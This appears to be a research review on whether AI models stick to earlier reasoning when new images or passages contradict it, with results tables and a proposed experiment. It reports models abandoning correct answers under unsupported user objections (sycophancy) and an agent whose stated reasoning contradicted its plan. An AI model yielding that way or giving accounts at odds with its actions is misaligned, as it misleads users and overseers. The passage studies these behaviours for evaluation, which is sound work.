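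Much of the difference between the layouts came from the order of the text. When the researchers moved the passages before the old reasoning in the separate request, Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B followed the passages 27 to 37 points less often, which closed 60% to 91% of the gap. For gpt-oss-20b, the drop was only 7 points on HotpotQA and 20 on MuSiQue, so putting the reasoning in the model's thinking, or the instructions that came with it, mattered more than the order.

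VisualSwap puts the new image before the old reasoning, which is the less favorable order, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the image's position. Position probably doesn't explain all of it. When Fan and colleagues put the new image after the old reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking still seldom gave the correct answer for the new image, though unfinished responses may account for part of that result.

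Adding irrelevant passages also reduced how often Qwen3-14B followed the current evidence, from 60.1% of HotpotQA conflicts to 45.5%, even with a separate request. A small label in a crowded diagram could pose a similar problem.

The models also followed the old reasoning more often when it gave the original answer than when it gave the edited one. They may already have known the original fact, so an existing preference for that answer probably contributed. But that preference can't explain why, in continuation, the models followed the old reasoning in most conflicts whichever answer it gave.

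### Checking old reasoning or starting again

Li, Shi and Li tried two ways to correct Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA. The first added an instruction to check the old reasoning against the passages and follow the passages if the two conflicted. The model still gave the old answer in 73.6% of cases, compared with 72.2% without the instruction. The second let the model reason again and described the old reasoning as notes that might be outdated or wrong. The model then followed the current passages in 86.6% of cases, close to the 90.2% accuracy of its original reasoning.

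The first result resembles the one in VisualSwap, where a sentence about checking the figure also failed. In this test, however, the model had to answer straight after the instruction, with no room to check anything. The second result shows that a model can update even when old text stays in the context. It doesn't show whether the fresh reasoning or the warning about the notes caused the update, because the test combined them.

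The researchers also tested which part of the reasoning was useful and reached a different conclusion from Fan and colleagues. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, keeping only the final line gave accuracy within 2 points of that with the full text, while removing that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. When the researchers replaced the right answer in the reasoning with the title of an irrelevant passage, 39.9% to 63.6% of previously correct answers became wrong across the four sizes of Qwen3.

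The difference probably comes from the task. As in Pan and colleagues' experiment, the model had to answer immediately and could copy what it had already written, whereas Fan and colleagues let it continue reasoning. Li, Shi and Li also ran the final-line tests on ordinary questions, without changing the passages, so those tests don't show which part of the reasoning carries an outdated answer.

### Whose answer it is

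If a model keeps an answer because the answer is its own, attributing it to someone else should make the model more likely to change it. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in their experiment on the latitudes of cities, where Gemma 3 12B was much less likely to change its first answer when that answer was visible. When they told the model that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size, it changed its answer in 33.2% of cases, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%).

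Gemma gave weight to its own answer and almost none to another model's. Reasonable trust doesn't explain this pattern, because the other model's answer is extra information and should count for more than Gemma's own.

However, in a separate test, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers showed it an answer as its own. It changed the answer in 74.5% of cases when it was wrong and 8.8% when it was right, so it wasn't just copying. Clear evidence could overcome the effect of having already answered, which fits the fixed boost described in the opening section.

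Another test by Kumaran and colleagues is closer to an image swap, because the model could look up the answer instead of remembering it. The prompt listed 400 invented city names with their latitudes. The model changed its answer 33.2% of the time when the first answer was hidden, but only 17.2% of the time when it was visible. The bias toward the first answer therefore persisted with the evidence in view, though the evidence never changed and the first answer included no written reasoning.

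Wang and Koch (2026) found in *Beyond Sycophancy* that authorship matters much less in newer models. They used 78 moral dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale. For each dilemma, they chose a position the model didn't favor and presented it as a previous answer from the model, the user or another AI. The table shows how often three older models then preferred the planted position to their original one.

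| Model | Own answer (%) | User's answer (%) | Another AI's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 44 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 61 | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100 | 100 | 61 |

In the five newer models, the gap between the first and last columns was only 5 to 27 points. Most of the effect came from the word "your". Across the four models tested for this, removing "your" from "Note that your previous answer was..." made a clear difference, but removing "Note that" did not.

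Wang and Koch then added an argument for the model's original position. Seven of the eight models still kept 26% to 47% of the positions they had adopted. Who the answer was attributed to no longer made a detectable difference. GPT-4o, for example, kept about 24% regardless of who had supposedly given the answer. Wang and Koch conclude that authorship affects whether a model adopts a position but not whether it keeps it.

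The second half of that conclusion is less well supported. GPT-4o adopted another AI's position in only 17% of trials, probably those in which its own preference was weakest. It adopted positions labelled as its own in nearly every trial, even when it strongly preferred something else. Because the two groups of trials differ in this way, the fact that adopted positions survived the counterargument equally often in both doesn't show that authorship had stopped mattering. The counterargument also came in a fresh request that restated the planted position, so the model had no record of having adopted it.

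In their separate requests, Li, Shi and Li found that labelling the old reasoning as the model's own didn't make models rely on it more. Authorship may matter less when the text gives reasons, because a bare answer gives a model little to judge except its source. The label also didn't move the reasoning from the user's message into the model's own turn, where Tsui found that models correct errors less often.

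None of these attribution tests used images. A comparable test for a vision-language model would keep the old derivation and the new diagram in the same places and change only the derivation's stated author.

### Giving way to objections and updating on evidence

A model may change its answer for a good reason or just because a user disagrees. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. Unsupported yielding is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons when a user disagrees without giving new information. Rational updating is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects after receiving a relevant note.

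The table gives averages over four sets of text questions. In the last column, the user presents the same note as a personal opinion.

| Model | Unsupported yielding (%) | Rational updating (%) | Updating, note presented as opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

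Qwen3 resisted objections far better than the Llama models did, but it updated on evidence almost as often. Resistance to a user's opinion therefore poorly predicts how a model will respond to a new image, which is another reason not to apply the 3.1-point result directly to image swaps.

A model can update often without judging the evidence well. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1 corrected 79.9% of its wrong answers after seeing the evidence, but it also abandoned 91.2% of its right answers after an objection that offered no evidence. Some of its corrections may therefore have come from a general readiness to switch. Measuring commitment would also require knowing how often the models answer correctly when they have the note from the start.

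Training a model to resist pressure can also make it update less when it should. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 to keep correct answers under pressure, its yielding on the fact-checking questions fell by 32.9 points, but its rational updating fell by about 50. Training a vision-language model to stand by its answers could similarly make it less responsive to new images.

In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, the same objection could lead one model to write out calculations and another to change its answer without showing any. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed written calculations in 15% of its replies when there was no objection. After four of the six polite objections, it did so in 70% to 91% of replies, and at least 84.6% of those replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any calculation, and when a user stated the opposite opinion,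 it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

In VisualSwap, the models' recovery after a user asked them to look again is more like Sonnet's behavior, because they had to read the picture to find the new answer.

### Placing the image after the text

In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the order of a photograph and its description affects a model's answer. They took 240 photographs from each of two collections and wrote descriptions that were wrong about one fact, such as the color of a cup. The prompt told the model to answer from the image. They kept the instruction first and the question last, and swapped only the photograph and the description. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that matched the photograph.

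| Model and collection | Image alone (%) | Image, then false text (%) | False text, then image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GQA | 91.5 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| Idefics3-8B, GQA | 89.6 | 41.0 | 67.7 |
| Pixtral-12B, GQA | 91.5 | 23.5 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, VQAv2 | 99.2 | 70.0 | 85.0 |
| Idefics3-8B, VQAv2 | 97.5 | 66.9 | 95.0 |
| Pixtral-12B, VQAv2 | 97.1 | 61.7 | 75.8 |

Every model followed the image more often when it came last, by 12 to 28 points. Three speech models also followed recordings more often when they came last, by 10 to 28 points. But this order rarely removed the influence of the false text. With the image last, accuracy was still 2.5 to 56 points lower than with the image alone.

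The order mattered mainly when the two sources disagreed. With an unrelated description, moving the image changed accuracy by less than 3 points, so the models could usually read the image in either position. The experiment can't show whether putting the image later increases its influence or reduces the text's, because the swap moves both. In the log-odds model, the change could be in t, in w or in both.

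A general preference for whatever comes last doesn't fully explain the result. When Li, Wang and colleagues removed the photograph and swapped a correct description with a false one, the later description had more influence in some cases and less in others. The effects ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 points. Telling the models to prefer the image left most or all of the order effect in place.

An earlier study, *Words or Vision*, had found the opposite for one model, which relied on the text more when the image came last. Li, Wang and colleagues traced such reversals to the prompt layout, in which the image swapped places with a block containing the task instructions, a warning and the false description. With that layout, putting the image last lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy by 28.6 points on 807 questions. When they kept the instructions and warning before both the image and the description,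 putting the image last raised accuracy by 9.5 points.

This matters when comparing image-swap studies. Fan and colleagues' version with a new user turn puts the picture later, but it also repeats the question and ends the model's earlier turn, so the result can't isolate the effect of position. To measure that effect, researchers would have to move only the picture and keep the turns and instructions the same.

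The descriptions here were short and came from a user, and a long derivation in the model's own turn may be harder to overcome. But the results contradict any general claim that models resist visual evidence because it arrives late. They suggest that placing VisualSwap's new image after the old reasoning would help. Zhu, Chen and colleagues showed models two pictures in one conversation and found that some resisted the later picture, while others hardly did.

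### Closer views of the same picture

Some systems regularly give a model new images after it has started to reason. *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies one such system for large pictures. A model often has too few image tokens to capture fine detail across a whole scene, so the model in this system first sees the full picture, then writes down its thoughts and requests a close-up crop of one area. It can repeat the last two steps before answering.

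The FOVEA method adjusts the crop before the model receives it. It tries slightly larger and smaller versions and prompts the model to judge whether each contains enough detail to answer the question. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmark scores.

| Model | Full picture only (%) | Crops the model requests (%) | Crops adjusted by FOVEA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 70.9 | 72.5 | 74.9 |
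| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B Instruct | 73.3 | 75.1 | 77.7 |

On satellite and aerial images, where the relevant object may be tiny, the larger model's accuracy rose from 45.1% with ordinary crops to 54.7% with a version that plans one step ahead.

Models can therefore use images that arrive after they have written some reasoning. This is weaker evidence that they can change an answer they have already reached. A crop usually adds detail to the first view rather than contradicting it, and the model may have left the question open until it saw the crop. Average scores don't show how often a model settled on an answer and then changed it. A more direct test would require an answer before each crop and use cases in which the crop disproves that answer.

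### Noticing a change without acting on it

Even a model that reports new evidence correctly may not use it in its decision. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as agents that plan trips and choose places in a simulation of six real cities. Restaurants could close and traffic could change while an agent worked. The agent learned about these changes mostly through text from its tools, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models respond to new images.

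On 149 matched tasks, average success fell from 19.1% when nothing changed to 5.7% when relevant conditions changed, mainly because agents didn't check again. They made most of their searches early and saw every relevant change in only 14.1% of runs.

The runs in which the agent saw every change are more relevant here. It reported the changes correctly in 76.7% of these runs but made the right final decision in only 43.1%. In 36.4% of these runs, it reported the changes correctly and still decided wrongly.

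In one of the paper's worked examples, an agent's explanation disagrees with its decision, though nothing had changed in this case. A user asked for a department store that opened by 09:00. Claude Opus 5 found twice that Selfridges in London opened at 10:00 and repeated that time in its explanation, but still put the store in the plan.

This resembles the gap between seeing an image and using it, but it isn't necessarily commitment to an earlier decision. The tasks have many requirements, and the agents usually failed even when the world stayed the same. When three of the models received every necessary update directly, their average success was 16.3%, compared with 21.9% when nothing changed. That loss is much smaller than when they had to discover the changes themselves. We can't count the remaining errors as resistance without knowing how often the agents kept their earlier decisions,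 and the success rates don't distinguish those cases from new mistakes.

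## A test that would separate commitment from answer preference

A model that still answers 120° may be committed to that answer, or its old text may outweigh the new 50° label. We can tell these apart by varying the strength of the new visual evidence while keeping the old text the same. Studies have run parts of this experiment, but apparently no published study has run it with a model's own reasoning about an earlier image.

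### Why one drop in accuracy isn't enough

In the log-odds model from the opening section, L = b + t + w·v, one measurement of L can't determine both the text's pull, t, and the weight on the image, w. The table shows this with invented numbers for two models with no standing preference (b = 0). Each cell gives L, with the probability of answering 130° rather than 120° in brackets.

| Image | No earlier text | Stronger pull (t = −5, w = 1) | Weaker pull, lower weight (t = −3, w = 0.5) |
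|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, v = 4 | +4 (98%) | −1 (27%) | −1 (27%) |
| Sharp, v = 8 | +8 (over 99.9%) | +3 (95%) | +1 (73%) |

With the blurred image, the old text lowers accuracy from 98% to 27% in both models and shifts the log-odds by 5 in both. A study that used only this image would find no difference between them, however many questions it asked. Sharpening the image raises L by 4 in one model but by only 2 in the other. Two levels of clarity are therefore enough to find the weight:

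w = (L₂ − L₁) / (v₂ − v₁)

This gives 4/4 = 1 for one model and 2/4 = 0.5 for the other. Subtracting w·v from L leaves b + t, and asking the question with no image or earlier text gives b.

The calculation assumes that the text's influence stays the same as the image gets clearer. That may be wrong if a model relies more on its notes when it can hardly read the picture. Testing more than two levels of clarity would show whether a straight line fits.

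### Varying the clarity of images and passages

Barua and colleagues took this approach with conflicting images and passages. They used six levels of blur, up to a radius of 32 pixels, and six levels of scrambled text, which made 36 combinations per question. Their formula for a model's leaning when it has both sources is

s = π₀ + β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V

where a positive s favors the passage's answer. The model's leaning from the question alone is π₀, and e_T and e_V are the shifts that the passage and the image each cause on their own. The weights β_T and β_V give the fraction of each shift that remains when the model has both. Apart from the reversed sign, π₀ corresponds to b, β_T·e_T to t, e_V to v and β_V to w.

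Simpler rules explained less of the variance in the models' leanings. The drop was 22 to 35 percentage points for a rule in which the model follows whichever source makes it more confident, and 14 to 32 points for a rule that fixes both weights at 1.

The weights also carried over to other kinds of damage. When the researchers blacked out parts of the images and made the passages vaguer, the weights fitted to blurred images and scrambled passages predicted the new results almost as well as freshly fitted weights, within 2.1 points of variance explained. The weight on the image therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of a model on a given type of question, separate from how much evidence a particular image provides.

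However, a fitted weight (β_V) below 1 doesn't by itself show commitment. On the two sets of photographs, β_V ranged from 0.59 to 0.82 when fitted to individual questions, and from 0.84 to 1.12 when fitted to averages over many questions. Noise in the measured image evidence would make the weights from individual questions too low, and averaging reduces that noise. To show commitment, an experiment would have to find a lower weight with the model's own reasoning than with a comparison text, using the same measurements for both.

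The study can't make that comparison because it tests supplied passages rather than the model's own earlier reasoning. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) has the same limit. It combines misleading documents with images at three levels of blur, and counts an integration error only when a model's choice contradicts the sum of what the image and the document favored separately. This avoids blaming a model for following the text when it can't read the image.

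### Starting from the same preference

A full derivation probably makes a model prefer 120° more strongly than a bare "the answer is 120°" does. If the model updates less after the derivation, that stronger starting preference may be the only reason.

How often a model changes its answer can depend heavily on how consistent its answers were beforehand. In Huang and Zhang's moral questions, a user's fairly confident disagreement changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often on stories where the model's own answers had been divided than on stories where all 21 had agreed. Even a constant push in log-odds would produce a similar pattern, because it changes the probability most when that probability is near 50%.

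The conditions should therefore match on answer preference before the new image appears. Researchers could measure L with the old text and a blank gray image in view, then compare only conditions with about the same value. This makes b + t about equal across conditions, so any difference in L with the new image should come from w.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of matching with text alone. Given either a list of 64 coin tosses or a summary of the counts, models estimated how often the coin lands heads. The researchers selected cases in which the two estimates differed by no more than 0.02, then added the same 16 tosses to both. An ideal observer would update by the same amount in both cases, but only one of six models did. In four models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In the remaining model, it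 moved 2.5 times as far after the list.

So two texts that lead a model to the same answer can differ in how open they leave it to new evidence. The difference largely disappeared in the three models that the researchers let reason before answering. These models wrote out the counts and then gave the old evidence the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form, close to the true 64. An image test should therefore measure both the immediate answer and the answer after fresh reasoning.

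Choosing only questions on which a bare answer influences the model as strongly as a full derivation could distort the results, because such questions are probably unusual. A better way to match the two would be to weaken the stronger text on the same question, for example by changing "the marked angle is 60°" to "the marked angle looks like about 60°".

Kumaran and colleagues instead used trials in which the adviser gave no answer to measure the boost a model gets from seeing its own answer. They subtracted this boost before comparing the model with an ideal Bayesian observer. This separates a fixed boost from the weight the model gives new evidence, but they subtracted probabilities rather than log-odds, so the correction is less reliable near 0% or 100%.

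### The combined design

The full experiment would show the same new diagram after different versions of the earlier text.

| Earlier text | In the angle problem |
|---|---|
| None | Only the question and the 50° diagram |
| Answer only | "My previous answer was 120°" |
| Reasoning without the answer | The 60° reading and the rule about straight lines |
| Reasoning and answer | The full derivation, ending in 120° |
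| Reasoning with a different answer | The 60° reading and the rule, followed by "the answer is 110°" |
| Someone else's text | The full derivation, in the same place but attributed to another model |
| Unrelated text | The same length, with nothing about angles |

The unrelated text is there to detect a loss of attention caused by length alone.

Researchers would run each version at several levels of clarity, with the image before the text in one arm and after it in another. If w falls in only one of these layouts, the layout is at least part of the cause.

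Fan and colleagues come closest to this design on images, but they report no averages for the reasoning alone or the answer alone, and they don't vary the image's clarity. Shi and colleagues vary how much of the old text remains, but not the image's clarity or the type of text.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the prediction of each explanation if it were the only cause. In practice, several could apply at once.

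| Explanation | Text that leads to 120° | Answer when the reasoning implies 120° but the text states 110° | Weight on the image (w) | Effect of saying that the image has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing preference | None needed | 120° | Unchanged | None |
| Anchoring on the answer span | Any that states 120° | 110° | Unchanged | Little |
| Stale-evidence reuse | Any with the 60° premise | 120° | Unchanged | Little |
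| Commitment | Any in which the model settles on 120° | Whichever it settled on | Lower than with matched text that reaches no conclusion | No clear prediction |
| Loss of attention | None in particular | No clear prediction | Lower with any long text, even unrelated text | Little |
| Reasonable trust in earlier notes | Any that seems reliable | Probably 120°, with less confidence | Unchanged | The text's pull shrinks |

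The most direct test of commitment compares the full derivation with the reasoning that stops before the answer, after matching the two on answer preference. If w is lower with the full derivation, reaching the answer has made the model less responsive to the image. If commitment also depends on the answer being the model's own, w should rise when the prompt attributes the text to someone else. Under reasonable trust, the attribution should instead change t, depending on how reliable the other author seems.

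*Martingale Score* (2025) measures entrenchment by how well a model's starting belief predicts the direction of its update. A rational model's updates shouldn't be predictable in this way when the evidence could point in either direction. After an image swap, however, the new evidence always contradicts the prior answer, so even an ideal model's updates would be predictable, and the score can't replace this test.

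### Practical requirements

The version without an answer must neither state nor imply one, so its text should stop before the subtraction, and the test can't use questions whose premise is already the answer.

One arm should tell the model that the image has changed, since this best separates reasonable trust from reuse of stale evidence. A control should give the same message when the image hasn't changed.

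Researchers also need to measure v at every level of clarity without any earlier text. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that many answers stayed the same even under severe blur, so an unchanged answer to a blurred image might have nothing to do with old reasoning. Blur can also remove fine detail too quickly. On scanned documents, a blur radius of 2 pixels was enough to switch one of Barua and colleagues' models from the answer in the image to the one in the passage. For a small "50°" label, researchers would need finer steps of blur or another method, such as gradually reducing the contrast.

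Two different behaviors can also produce the same average weight. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), models received a blurry picture of a marker and text giving a range for its value. Between 39% and 78% of answers were exactly the midpoint of that range. An average weight of 0.3 on the image often meant that a model copied the text on most trials and read the image on the rest. Results from individual trials would show whether earlier reasoning weakens the image's influence on every trial or makes the model ignore the image on some trials.

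The answer margin compares only two answers, so researchers should also count answers that match neither image. *Chartographer* (2026) gave models an altered chart after they had correctly answered a question about the original. When the models failed on the altered chart, they gave a new wrong answer more often than they repeated the old one. The margin can also favor a different answer from the one the model finally writes. Barua and colleagues found that the margin and the written answer agreed in 75% to 82% of cases in which the model chose consistently after reasoning.

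Finally, the test should include mistakes that models make on their own. Researchers could show a model a blurred diagram, keep the cases in which it misreads 50° as 60°, and then give it a sharp copy, much as a user might provide a clearer scan of the same page. The test would still need the no-text condition, because some of these mistakes would come from a standing preference for 120°.
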